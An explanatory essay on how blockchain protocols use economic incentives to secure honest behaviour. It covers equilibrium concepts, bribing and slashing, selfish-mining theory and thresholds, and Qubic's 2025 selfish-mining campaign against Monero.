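# Mechanism design in blockchain protocols: how incentives are meant to secure honest behaviour, and where they fail

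## What it means for a protocol to make honesty pay

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in common, each with its own copy and none with authority over the rest. In an open blockchain, anyone can join, anonymously or under several names, and leave without notice. Bitcoin, announced in 2008 by a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, was the first of these to work in practice. Cheaters have no employer or contract to hold them to account, and often no known address, so designers rely on financial incentives. The protocol pays coins to participants who follow its rules, and many newer designs also destroy coins belonging to those who break them. The theory comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. Researchers apply it to blockchains to work out the conditions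 under which participants who care only about profit will follow the protocol.

### One ledger among strangers

Digital money is easy to copy. Someone who pays a merchant can try to send the same coins elsewhere afterwards, which is called a double spend. A bank prevents this by keeping the only list of payments and refusing the second one. Nakamoto wanted a system without a bank. *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008), the e-mail that announced it, lists among the system's main properties that it has no mint and that "Participants can be anonymous". Without a bank, everybody has to agree on which payment came first, and a simple vote will not settle it, since one person can pose as thousands of voters. Nakamoto's paper *Bitcoin*, which the e-mail announced, proposes letting people vote with computing power.

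Participants called miners collect transactions into blocks. Each block contains a short fingerprint of the previous block, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters that block. To publish a block, a miner must find a value that, when hashed with the block's contents, gives a result starting with a required number of zeros. Miners can find this value only by trial and error, but anyone can check it with a single calculation. This scheme is called proof of work. The successful miner receives new coins and the transaction fees, and each miner's chance of success is proportional to its hashrate share, α, the fraction of the network's mining power that it controls.

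The chain can split when two miners publish competing blocks at nearly the same moment. Miners then follow the longest-chain rule, which means they accept the branch with the most work behind it and build on that. When a longer branch displaces blocks that people had already accepted, the result is a reorganisation. A double spender causes one deliberately. He pays the merchant, secretly builds a branch in which the coins return to him, and releases it once it is longer. Nakamoto showed that an attacker whose share of the mining power, α, is less than half has a probability of (α/(1−α))^z of ever catching up from z blocks behind. A merchant who wants the risk below 0.1% must wait for 5 further blocks against an attacker with a tenth of the power, and for 24 against one with three tenths. An attacker with more than half always catches up eventually, but even he cannot take coins that were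 never his, because he cannot forge their owners' signatures.

Proof of stake replaces computing power with coins. Validators lock up coins, called their stake, for the right to propose blocks and vote on them. In many designs, a block becomes final once more than two thirds of the validators have signed it. Because the stake is held inside the system, the protocol can destroy it when a validator provably cheats. This penalty is called slashing, and it can't be applied to miners because they lock up no deposit.

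### From faulty machines to self-interested ones

Computer scientists had worked on agreement among unreliable machines long before Bitcoin. Their usual model has 3f + 1 machines, of which at most f are Byzantine, meaning they may do anything, and the rest follow the protocol. A decision needs 2f + 1 signatures. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, so they share at least one honest machine. Two conflicting decisions cannot both get enough signatures, because that machine will not sign both.

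Assuming a limit on the number of faults is reasonable when faults are breakdowns or isolated break-ins. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) points out that this assumption is much harder to defend when every operator would profit from the same deviation. The paper describes a backup service in which, for instance, 500 students in a dormitory would store one another's files. Each student wants the storage but would rather not provide any. The paper's model therefore has Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants, whose initials give the model its name. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when it leaves them worse off, while rational participants deviate if and only if it raises their net benefit. The paper distinguishes protocols that keep working whatever the rational participants do from a narrower class in which following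 the protocol exactly is also in every rational participant's interest.

The model bridges the two traditions, but its assumptions suit a closed group such as a dormitory. A trusted authority controls who can join and ties each key to a person. Rational participants have a known utility function and do not collude; anyone who colludes is treated as Byzantine and counts toward the limit on Byzantine participants. An open blockchain has no such authority, and its validators often coordinate in pools.

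Security is harder to guarantee once validators are allowed to collude. In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2025) studied proof-of-stake protocols in which users accept a payment based on validators' signatures alone. They observe that if a conventional protocol already has as many Byzantine validators as it can tolerate, a single rational validator is enough to break the system, because the Byzantine ones can bribe it. They proved that when message delays have no known limit, no protocol of this type is secure once Byzantine and rational validators together reach a third of the total. When delays have a known limit, the threshold is two thirds.

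*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) goes further and requires no honest validators. It instead needs at least one honest, permanently online computer that stores and relays the signatures without voting or holding stake, and users must wait before accepting a payment. Under these conditions, honest users never accept conflicting ledgers, whatever the validators do. But an attacker with just under a third of the validators can spend his own fee income on bribes to keep transactions out, up to nearly half of the available fees in each block.

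### Equilibrium, dominance and coalitions

Game theorists usually take the rules as given and predict what the players will do. *8 reasons why blockchain mechanism design is hard* (Roughgarden) calls mechanism design "inverse game theory" because the designer starts from the outcome and looks for a game in which that outcome is an equilibrium. Leonid Hurwicz began the general theory, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it; the three shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics for this work. Blockchain developers use the word "cryptoeconomics", which *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (Ito, 2024) traces to the community around Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as payments. The developer Vlad Zamfir first used the word publicly in a 2015 talk. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, later explained that it combines cryptography, which proves things about messages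 already sent, with economic incentives, which encourage the system to keep its desired properties in future. Ito notes that economists and computer scientists were already proposing mechanism design for networks without a central computer by 2000.

The basic concept is the Nash equilibrium. Write s*ᵢ for the strategy assigned to player i, s*₋ᵢ for the strategies assigned to everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The assignment is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

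uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ).

In words, nobody gains by changing course alone. For a blockchain, s* is normally the situation in which everyone runs the prescribed software.

A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition, because it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. The standard example is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 100 can do no better than bid 100. If the best rival bid is 80, she wins and pays 80, and no other winning bid would change the price. If the best rival bid is 120, she could win only by overpaying. This guarantee fails on a blockchain, as Roughgarden explains, because an untrusted block producer runs the auction and can insert a fake bid of 99 to make her pay almost her full value.

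Both definitions consider only deviations by a single player, so they miss the joint deviation available in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two suspects gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so confession is dominant, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. A strong Nash equilibrium, a concept due to Robert Aumann, excludes such cases by requiring that no group of players can deviate together so that all its members gain. Coalition-proofness is more lenient, since it counts a joint deviation only if that deviation is itself immune to further deviations. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) describes the idea this way and credits it to Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston. An agreement to stay silent is not immune, because each suspect would gain by confessing, so mutual confession is coalition-proof even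 though it is not a strong Nash equilibrium.

Coalition-proofness fits players who can talk but cannot make binding commitments, according to *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024). Blockchain users can make such commitments through a smart contract, a program that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules. Colluders can use one to commit to side payments in advance, so a pact that they would ordinarily break can hold. Strong equilibrium is therefore the safer test for a protocol, but few games have one. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) gives this rarity as a reason for returning to a weaker equilibrium, in which each rational participant, acting alone, prepares for the worst that the Byzantine participants could do.

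"Incentive compatible" has several meanings in this literature. In classical mechanism design, it means that people do best by reporting their true preferences. Under a typical blockchain definition, given in *SettleFL* (2026), honest play maximises each player's payoff if all the others follow the protocol. This is a Nash condition, so it does not rule out a group gaining by deviating together. Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, note a looser use, in which the term means only that joining the protocol is better than not joining. A claim of incentive compatibility is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies what the other participants may do.

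### Nakamoto's greedy attacker

The Bitcoin paper's short section on incentives mostly explains how new coins and fees reward miners, but a few sentences address why honesty pays. Nakamoto considers a greedy attacker with more computing power than all the honest participants together, who could use it either to take back his own payments or to mine new coins. Nakamoto argues that the attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", because the rules give him more new coins than everyone else combined, while fraud would undermine the system and the value of what he owns.

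Nakamoto's argument compares two payoffs, and it has some force. Mining income continues for as long as the system does, whereas a double spend recovers only the attacker's own recent payments and may drive away the users whose demand supports the coin's price. But Nakamoto gave no figures and proved no equilibrium, saying only that the attacker "ought" to find honesty more profitable. The argument assumes that the attacker holds most of his wealth in bitcoin and would not gain from the damage itself, as a rival or someone betting on a lower price would. It also considers only two options, honest mining and double spending. A miner can, for example, follow every rule about what a valid block contains and still profit by delaying publication of his blocks, a tactic known as selfish mining that does not require a majority.

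### The compliance inequality

A small example makes the comparison exact. A participant can deviate from the protocol and gain g. The protocol detects the deviation with probability q and then destroys L of the participant's coins, though he keeps the gain either way. If honest behaviour counts as zero, deviating is worth g − qL on average, so compliance pays when

g ≤ qL.

If honesty and deviation pay equally, the convention is to assume that a participant stays honest, because rewriting one's software takes some effort. Suppose the gain from deviating is g = 10, the chance of detection is q = 0.5 and the penalty is L = 32. The expected penalty is 16, so deviating loses 6 on average. If an outsider offers a bribe of 8, the gain rises to 18 and deviating earns 2 on average, even though the protocol itself hasn't changed. Any bribe above 6 would be enough to make deviating profitable. To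 withstand a bribe of 8, a designer would have to raise the penalty to 36 or the chance of detection to 0.5625.

Published models use more elaborate versions of the same calculation. In their 2026 paper, Avarikioti and colleagues define a validator's utility as rewards plus bribes plus its share of any double-spent money, minus the stake it loses. Detection is close to certain when two conflicting signatures prove the offence, and punishment deters only if the gain is smaller than the stake at risk. They note that the gain from double spending has no natural ceiling over a long series of blocks, so it can exceed the limited stake.

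Honest participants can also incur the penalty by accident. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2022) mentions operators who keep a spare copy of their software in case the first one crashes. If both copies become active at the same time, they may produce conflicting blocks and be penalised. If honest participants lose L by accident with probability r, the condition becomes g ≤ (q − r)L. With r = 0.2, the right-hand side of the example drops from 16 to 9.6, so the original gain of 10 makes cheating profitable without any bribe.

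Nakamoto's remark that an attacker would undermine his own wealth also depends on the price of the coin. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, modelled a briber who pays in dollars. If he pays anyone who breaks the rules, whether or not the attack succeeds, and there is no penalty, honesty is not an equilibrium, because one participant breaking the rules does not bring the system down and the bribe is pure gain. Slashing can make honesty an equilibrium again. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone accepts the bribe, and the more the attack would lower the coin's price, the less it costs the briber to maintain.

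A validator who refuses a bribe while all the others accept keeps her 32 coins, but if the attack cuts the price by three quarters, they are worth only what 8 were worth before. A bribe slightly above that amount will therefore persuade her to join the attack, even if she is certain to be detected. Fear for one's own wealth may well restrain a single large holder who decides the outcome alone, but among many small holders it can make each more willing to take the bribe.

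### Assumptions behind the proof

All these results hold only for the game the analyst has written down. Halpern (2008) complained in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that Nash equilibrium does not account for faulty players, coalitions, the cost of computation, or players unaware of some of the available moves. A proof that honesty pays in a blockchain protocol needs assumptions about the available actions, all the payoffs, who may collude, and who enforces the penalty.

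A proof's list of possible actions is always incomplete, since participants run open-source software and can change it as they please. In their 2022 paper, Karakostas and colleagues found proof-of-stake protocols that give validators no reason to sign conflicting blocks but give them a reason to abstain. A proof that covered only the signing of conflicting blocks would be correct, but readers could easily think it proves more than it does.

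*Rationality-proof consensus* (2018) notes that a protocol's author chooses what counts as a cost or a benefit. Authors leave out small costs and outside income, such as the bribe above. For example, validators are supposed to check a block before voting for it, but checking takes effort, and each can assume the others are doing it. Reynouard and colleagues showed that following a standard voting protocol is almost never an equilibrium once the payoffs include this effort. Fines for detectable lapses restored honest checking, and fines combined with deliberately planted errors did so across a wide range of numbers of rational and Byzantine participants. People may also interpret a payoff differently from the designer. Azouvi and Hicks cite Gneezy and Rustichini's study of a nursery that fined parents for collecting their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare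 and came even later, and they did not return to their old habits when the nursery dropped it.

Collusion is a harder problem for protocol designers than for traditional mechanism designers. Roughgarden observes that traditional designers mostly analyse manipulation by individuals and leave collusion to the law, because bidders can sign a contract not to collude and a court can deal with those who do. Protocol designers can rely on the law much less, and attackers may have smart contracts that pay bribes automatically.

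The same weakness affects the penalty. Slashing takes effect only when validators record the evidence in a block, so if the offenders control what goes into the blocks, the q in the inequality may be close to zero. The 2026 model of Avarikioti and colleagues rewards enforcement by dividing the slashed stake among the validators who record the evidence. Even there, L applies only until validators withdraw their stake. After that, a rational validator will sign a false version of the old history for any positive sum, so a user who has been offline for longer than the stake stays locked may be unable to tell the false ledger from the true one.

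## Bitcoin mining: when withholding blocks pays more than publishing them

Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* that a large enough Bitcoin miner can earn more by keeping some blocks secret and choosing when to release them, a strategy they named selfish mining. It breaks Bitcoin's rule that miners publish a block as soon as they find it, and the delay gives someone else time to publish a competing block and collect the reward. Bahack devised a version of the strategy independently, according to *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014).

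The most likely selfish miner is a pool. Someone mining alone at home can wait years for a block, so most miners join pools, whose members share the rewards in proportion to the work they contribute. A pool that acts on a manager's instructions counts here as one miner, and its hashrate share α is the sum of its members' shares.

### The lead, the tie and the release

Suppose one pool mines selfishly while everyone else follows the protocol. The pool finds each new block with probability α, and an honest miner finds it with probability 1 − α. The pool's next step depends on its lead, the number of blocks by which its secret branch is longer than the public chain.

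At the start, all miners extend the same public chain and the pool has no lead. If an honest miner finds the next block, the pool accepts it and continues from there. If the pool finds the block, it keeps the block secret, which gives it a one-block lead, and starts mining the next one.

From a lead of one, the pool may find a second block and extend its lead to two. If an honest miner finds a block first, the pool immediately publishes its hidden block, and the network has two branches of equal length. Bitcoin's software stays with whichever branch it received first, so the honest miners may split between the two. Eyal and Sirer write γ for the share of honest mining power that works on the pool's block during such a tie. The next block settles the matter:

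- With probability α the pool finds it. Both of the pool's blocks count, and the honest block drops out of the chain.
- With probability γ(1 − α) an honest miner finds it on top of the pool's block. Each side gets one block.
- With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α) an honest miner finds it on top of the honest block. The honest miners get two blocks and the pool loses its own.

A two-block lead is safe. If an honest miner then finds a block, the pool publishes both hidden blocks. Its branch is one block longer, so everyone switches to it and the honest block is lost. With a longer lead, the pool publishes one old block for each block the honest miners find and keeps the rest hidden until its lead is down to one. Then it publishes everything. A pool with less than half of the mining power can't stay ahead forever, so it eventually reaches this point.

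The pool therefore risks losing a block only when it is withholding exactly one. In return, it gets honest miners to spend computing power on a branch that it can often make worthless.

### Losing blocks and still earning more

The pool also loses blocks in ties, so the strategy is profitable only if the honest miners lose proportionally more. Take a pool with α = 0.35 and γ = 0, meaning that no honest miner works on the pool's block in a tie. In the long run the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it, which determines how common each state is. The pool has no hidden block and no tie to resolve about 50% of the time. It leads by one block 18% of the time, by two 9%, and by three or more 11%. Ties make up the remaining 11% or so.

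Of every 100 blocks found, the pool finds 35 and the honest miners find 65, but only about 28 of the pool's blocks and 48 of the honest miners' end up in the chain. The pool therefore loses 21% of its work, and the honest miners lose 27% of theirs.

At first, this is a loss for the pool, which would have kept all 35 blocks by mining honestly. The gain comes from how Bitcoin sets the difficulty of its puzzles. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the protocol adjusts the difficulty so that the chain grows by one block every ten minutes on average. Selfish mining removes about a quarter of all blocks from the chain, so growth slows and the next adjustment makes the puzzles easier. The chain then returns to its normal pace, and each miner's income depends on its share of the blocks in the chain. A survey, *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains*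 (2024), notes that the strategy brings no benefit before this adjustment.

The pool's share of the chain, as Eyal and Sirer derived it from the state frequencies, is

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

For α = 0.35 and γ = 0, the numerator is 0.16415 and the denominator is 0.447875, so R is about 0.3665. The pool earns 36.65% of the rewards with 35% of the power, which is 4.7% more than its honest share. But it loses income at first. If the attack begins at the start of an adjustment period, that period lasts almost 19 days, and the pool earns about 740 block rewards in it instead of the roughly 940 it would have earned honestly. After that, it earns about 33 more block rewards every two weeks than it would by mining honestly, so it needs another six periods to recover the loss.

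Setting R greater than α gives the range in which selfish mining pays:

(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) < α < 1/2.

The threshold is 1/3 when γ = 0, 1/4 when γ = 0.5 and zero when γ = 1. When γ = 1, every honest miner works on the pool's block in a tie, so hiding a single block carries no risk and even the smallest miner gains. Eyal and Sirer's simulation of 1,000 miners with equal mining power matched the formula.

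They also argued that a pool could push γ close to 1 by connecting many computers with no mining power to the network. These would listen for honest blocks and help the pool spread its own block faster. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which fixes γ at 1/2 and the threshold at a quarter. Without such a change, they expected profit-seeking miners to keep joining a pool above the threshold until it had a majority, because each member's income rises as the pool grows.

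### Is Bitcoin incentive compatible?

By 2016, three groups had reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about whether honest mining is an equilibrium, because they were analysing different games. Kroll and colleagues argued in 2013 that following the longest chain is a Nash equilibrium, though only one of many. Eyal and Sirer wrote the same year that Bitcoin is not incentive compatible. Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2016) proved in *Blockchain Mining Games* that honest mining is an equilibrium as long as no miner is too large.

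Kroll and colleagues argue that miners have good reason to coordinate on a rule for choosing branches, because a block pays only if others build on it. Many rules can sustain themselves in this way. Kiayias and colleagues consider that analysis quite restricted. In the simpler of their two games, miners must publish every block immediately and can choose only which block to extend. Even there, a miner with more than 45.5% of the mining power does better by sometimes working from an older block, in the hope that his own branch will overtake the public one. They proved that the threshold lies between 36.1% and 45.5%, and they found it to be near 42% in experiments.

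In their second game, a miner must announce that he has found a block but can withhold the block itself, so nobody else can build on it. This could happen if a pool member announced a find and the pool's manager then withheld the block. They proved that honest mining is an equilibrium of this game if every miner has less than 30.8% of the mining power.

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary on Eyal and Sirer's paper, says that they questioned the assumption that all miners see the same chain. The second game suggests that secrecy matters less than control over when blocks are released. Honest miners follow the longest chain they can build on, so knowing about a withheld block doesn't change what they do, and selfish mining works just as well against them.

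The results are therefore compatible. If ties go to the honest side and blocks travel instantly, honest mining is an equilibrium among small miners but stops being one when one party controls about a third of the mining power. Some later authors denied that selfish mining is profitable at all. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* attributes their conclusion to incorrect models of the protocol and of how pools work.

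### The best possible strategy

Eyal and Sirer's formula shows when one particular strategy is profitable, but a miner below their threshold might still profit from a different one. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) therefore computed an attacker's best strategy when everyone else is honest. After each new block, the attacker can give up his branch, publish just enough blocks to overtake the public chain, publish just enough to tie with it, or wait.

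This is almost a Markov decision process, a standard kind of planning problem in which someone chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. Ordinary methods for such problems maximise a sum of rewards, but the attacker wants to maximise a ratio, his share of the chain. The researchers therefore guessed a share ρ, then gave the attacker 1 − ρ points for each of his blocks that entered the chain and subtracted ρ points for each honest one. If the best strategy under this scoring has a positive average score, the attacker can obtain more than ρ, and if the score is negative, the guess was too high. Repeatedly halving the range of guesses leads to the ρ at which the best average score is zero, which is the largest share he can get. Since a computer can't handle branches of unlimited length, they capped the length of the race and solved two versions, one giving the attacker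 slightly too few points at the cap and one slightly too many. The true value lies between the two answers. *Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains* (2020) later introduced a faster method for these computations.

The best strategies improve on Eyal and Sirer's only a little. At α = 1/3 and γ = 0, where basic selfish mining breaks even, the optimal strategy earns 33.7% of the rewards. At α = 0.475 it earns 80.2% instead of 78.3%. The improvement comes mainly from giving up later. A basic selfish miner gives up when the honest chain pulls ahead by one block, whereas an optimal attacker with about a third of the mining power keeps going with one block against two and gives up only at one against three. No strategy can earn a share above α/(1 − α), or about 54% for α = 0.35, because each of the attacker's blocks displaces at most one honest block.

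The same method exposed a weakness in the proposed remedy. If miners choose at random between branches of equal length, an attacker who catches up late still gets half of them to mine on his branch, whereas under the original rule they would have stayed with the branch they saw first. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that the threshold under random choice is 23.21%, slightly below the 25% that Eyal and Sirer had calculated. Sapirshtein and colleagues also pointed out that anyone who profits from selfish mining can attempt double spends at no extra cost, by placing a conflicting payment in the secret branch he is already building.

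They also prove that if blocks take any time to cross the network, the threshold disappears and every miner has some profitable deviation. In the proof, a miner behaves honestly until an accidental fork leaves his own long branch one block behind. He would lose the whole branch if he gave up, so he tries to find two blocks in a row, which succeeds with a probability of about α², where α is his share of the mining power. For a miner with a tenth of the power, the calculation requires a branch of at least nine blocks, trailing a branch one block longer. Eyal and Sirer put accidental forks at about one in every 60 blocks, and nearly all of them are very short, so a miner this small would almost never have a chance to use the deviation.

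*Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo, July 2026) locates the threshold almost exactly in a broader model, where miners can keep several hidden branches, stop mining for a while, or divide their mining power between an honest operation and a strategic one. The model also splits γ into γ⁺, which applies when the honest chain catches up with the deviating miner, and γ⁻, which applies when the deviating miner catches up with the honest chain. This distinction is sensible because honest miners who have already adopted their own block are harder to win over.

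For the lower bound, they search for a function V that gives every state x of the race a non-negative value, starts at zero, and satisfies

V(x) ≥ E[R − αL + V(x′)]

for every possible move. Here R is the number of the miner's blocks that the move adds to the settled chain, L is the growth of the public chain, and x′ is the next state. If such a function exists, the miner's blocks cannot exceed a share α of the chain's growth on average, so no deviation pays. For the upper bound, they calculate when three specific deviations become profitable, among them basic selfish mining. They evaluated a million pairs of γ⁻ and γ⁺ in exact arithmetic, and the two bounds never differed by more than 0.00000025. Since the threshold can only fall as either parameter rises, they could also guarantee an interval narrower than 0.001 for every pair in between.

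Sakurai and colleagues compare this with an earlier interval from 0.308 to 0.455, which combines the lower bound from the second game of Kiayias and colleagues with the upper bound from the first. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Eyal and Sirer's strategy had already lowered the upper bound to 1/3 for γ = 0. With both tie parameters at zero, the new formulas give a threshold of about 0.329. Delay lowers the threshold only modestly in this model, to about 0.325 if one in 60 of the other miners' blocks is wasted and none of the deviating miner's are.

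### Inertial mining

All these thresholds assume that honest miners switch to a longer branch as soon as they see one, and selfish mining exploits this. In April 2026, Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz proposed in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* that miners should switch less readily. Under their rule, called inertial mining, a miner publishes every block immediately and extends the public chain as usual. If a competing branch appears, the miner switches only if it is at least *I* blocks longer than the current one. If the miner's branch splits, all miners use a shared random signal to pick the same continuation.

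A selfish pool that reveals a branch one block longer than the public chain now gains nothing, because no other miners switch to it. The pool would need a lead of I blocks, and by Nakamoto's formula for catching up, a pool with 35% of the power has only about a 0.2% chance of ever getting ten blocks ahead. The researchers proved that if every miner has less than half of the power and I is large enough, inertial mining is an equilibrium in which each miner's share of the chain equals their share of the power.

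Ruling out selfish mining is the easy part of the proof. A long secret branch rarely succeeds, but when it does it wipes out many honest blocks at once, and there are countless other ways to deviate. The proof therefore keeps accounts. Suppose the miners have found T blocks, of which about (1 − α)T belong to honest miners. The deviating miner has L blocks in the chain and has pushed K honest blocks out of it. His share is L/(L + (1 − α)T − K), and a little algebra shows that this exceeds α only if

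αK + (1 − α)L > α(1 − α)T.

The proof attributes each displaced honest block to a "killer", a block that the deviating miner either withheld or built away from the branch the others were extending. The killer is usually the block at the same height in the winning chain, but if that block lies far along a run of such blocks, the first block of the run counts as the killer instead. Each block's impact is α times the number of honest blocks it displaced, plus 1 − α if it belongs to the deviating miner and ends up in the chain. Honest mining produces an average impact of α(1 − α) per block. The proof shows that with a large enough I no strategy can do better in the long run, because the risk of losing a killer block outweighs the honest blocks it is expected to displace.

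Miners could adopt the rule without changing Bitcoin's block format or what counts as a valid block. Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not calculate how large I has to be, but they conjecture that a practical value will be large enough unless some miner has extremely close to half of the mining power.

The rule's main drawback appears when the network splits by accident. If an outage divides the miners, each group builds its own branch, and after the connection returns neither group switches until one branch leads by I blocks. Two equally strong groups would need I² blocks on average to reach that lead. With I = 10 that is 100 blocks, or about 17 hours in which nobody can be sure which payments will stand. Under the present rule the next block usually settles a tie. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest an exception under which miners resolve one-block forks at random. They believe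 that their proof covers this variant, but their model does not include outages. The rule also depends on which branch a miner was working on before, so someone who has been offline cannot tell from the blocks alone which of two branches the others are working on.

### When fees replace the block reward

Blocks vary in value, although the analysis so far has treated them as equal. Fees differ from block to block, and the number of new bitcoins per block halves about every four years. It began at 50 and is now 3.125. Once it becomes negligible, miners will depend on fees.

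Carlsten and colleagues (2016) studied mining without the block reward, assuming that fees arrive at a steady rate and that each block can collect all the fees waiting. A block's value then grows with the time since the previous block, so one found within seconds is worth almost nothing. This favours a more selective form of selfish mining, in which the attacker hides a block only if its fees are below a cutoff β, because he loses little if the gamble fails. He publishes more valuable blocks at once. Miners may also undercut one another by leaving some fees unclaimed so that others prefer to build on their block.

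Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2025), in *Selfish Mining Under General Stochastic Rewards*, combined the two kinds of income and added a third, an occasional windfall. They had a real event in mind. In August 2024 the launch of a service called Babylon made users compete for space on Bitcoin, and fees jumped from 0.138 bitcoins in one block to 9.515 in the next. They stayed high for seven blocks, during which new coins made up only a quarter of miners' revenue. The researchers calculated the hashrate share at which the cutoff strategy starts to pay:

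| Income per block | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New coins only | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| New coins and steady fees | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| New coins, steady fees and windfalls | 0.18 | 0.09 |

With steady fees alone, withholding becomes profitable at 15% of the mining power or less, even when γ = 0. Variation in the value of blocks therefore makes the strategy attractive to much smaller miners. But the figures for mixed income assume that the sources of income are about equal in size, and Bahrani and colleagues leave more realistic proportions to future work. In the block just before the Babylon rush, fees were about 4% of the value of the new coins. The lower thresholds therefore apply better to Bitcoin under heavy demand or with a much smaller block reward than to an ordinary day on the network now.

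### Why selfish mining is rare on Bitcoin

Eyal and Sirer considered the danger imminent. In 2013 they noted that some pools already had more than 25% of the mining power, and at times more than 33%, and they urged miners to leave those pools. Yet Mueller-Frank and colleagues report that observers have seen little selfish mining in Bitcoin's more than sixteen years of operation. They also cite a 2024 study by Li, Campajola and Tessone that found statistical evidence consistent with selfish mining on several smaller proof-of-work chains, most strongly on Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. In 2025 Monero became the target of an open selfish-mining campaign.

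Part of the explanation is that, in the models, the basic strategy needs a pool that is both large and well connected, as Sapirshtein and colleagues point out. A poorly connected pool needs about a third of the network's mining power. Even with 35%, it gains less than 5% over honest mining, and only after roughly three months of earning less. Few pool managers would find this tempting, especially since members who dislike the early losses can take their machines elsewhere.

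The models also leave out the price of the coin, because they measure success by a miner's share of blocks. In the 35% example, a 4.5% fall in bitcoin's price would cancel the gain. Such a fall is plausible, because the attack would be hard to overlook. Eyal and Sirer observe that a pool can hide its identity by publishing from different addresses, but basic selfish mining on this scale would raise the proportion of discarded blocks from under 2% to about 25%. Mining companies have large sums invested in equipment, so a lasting loss of confidence in bitcoin would hurt them. Nakamoto similarly argued that an attacker would undermine his own wealth. That argument is more convincing here than for double spending, because the possible gain is so small.

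Eyal and Sirer also allowed that some miners might stay honest out of a sense of fairness or community, though they guessed that there were few of them. Bitcoin's history can't show how much each of these restraints has contributed to keeping miners honest, but different changes would weaken different restraints. Larger and more variable fees would increase the gain from withholding, and a miner who rents his machines, or who profits from something other than the coin he mines, has little reason to worry about the coin's price.

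## The Qubic campaign against Monero in 2025

Monero is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom and how much. Like Bitcoin, it uses proof of work, but its puzzle, RandomX, suits the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers. A new block appears about every two minutes. In August 2025 another blockchain project, Qubic, announced that it had taken over more than half of Monero's mining power and was using it for selfish mining. Qubic never held a lasting majority, but it openly withheld blocks for weeks, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the theory with a real attack.

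### Paying miners in another coin

Sergey Ivancheglo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency IOTA, leads Qubic. The project invited processor owners to mine Monero through its pool and paid them in its own token, QUBIC. According to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy*, Qubic sold the Monero coins (XMR) for a dollar-linked coin and used the money to buy and destroy QUBIC, which supports the token's price by shrinking its supply. Some of the proceeds went to the miners as a bonus. Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?* reports an even split and an offer of triple the usual profit.

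Bitcoin pools may have stayed honest partly because members might leave if withholding blocks cut their income. The subsidy weakened that restraint. Qubic's miners were paid according to the price of QUBIC and what Qubic chose to give them, so such losses affected them only indirectly.

Qubic did not need an enormous budget to compete for miners. Ved calculates in *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* that Monero issued about 430 XMR a day in August 2025, worth about $120,000. Fees added only 9 or 10 XMR a day. Qubic's own report on one of its week-long accounting periods that month, summarised in ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report*, lists about 750 XMR mined and about $200,000 in QUBIC paid to miners and the operators of Qubic's main nodes. At Ved's price the XMR was worth about $210,000, so the payout was roughly equal to the Monero income, not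 three times as much. The 750 XMR was only a quarter of what Monero issues in a week.

### The claim of a majority

Qubic's share of Monero's mining power rose from 2% in May 2025 to as much as 40% in July, then fell to between 10% and 15% after Monero miners organised a boycott, according to an analyst quoted in DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic's thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt*. On 12 August Qubic declared that it had passed 51%. It had caused a six-block reorganisation and orphaned 60 valid blocks, removing them from the chain. The Defiant's *Monero faces network reorg community split over Qubic role* reports that analysts at BitMEX Research saw no evidence of a double spend.

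The Qubic community then hired Deshe, one of its harshest critics, to check the claim. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe used access to the wallet that collected Qubic's rewards to prove that Qubic mined 250 of the 699 blocks accepted in the 24 hours to noon on 12 August, or 36%. Selfish mining can inflate a miner's share of the chain, so Deshe put Qubic's share of mining power at between 28% and 35%. The lower figure requires γ, the share of honest mining power that works on the selfish miner's block in a tie, to be close to 1. Later measurements found γ close to zero, which puts Qubic's share of mining power at about 34.5% under Eyal and Sirer's formula.

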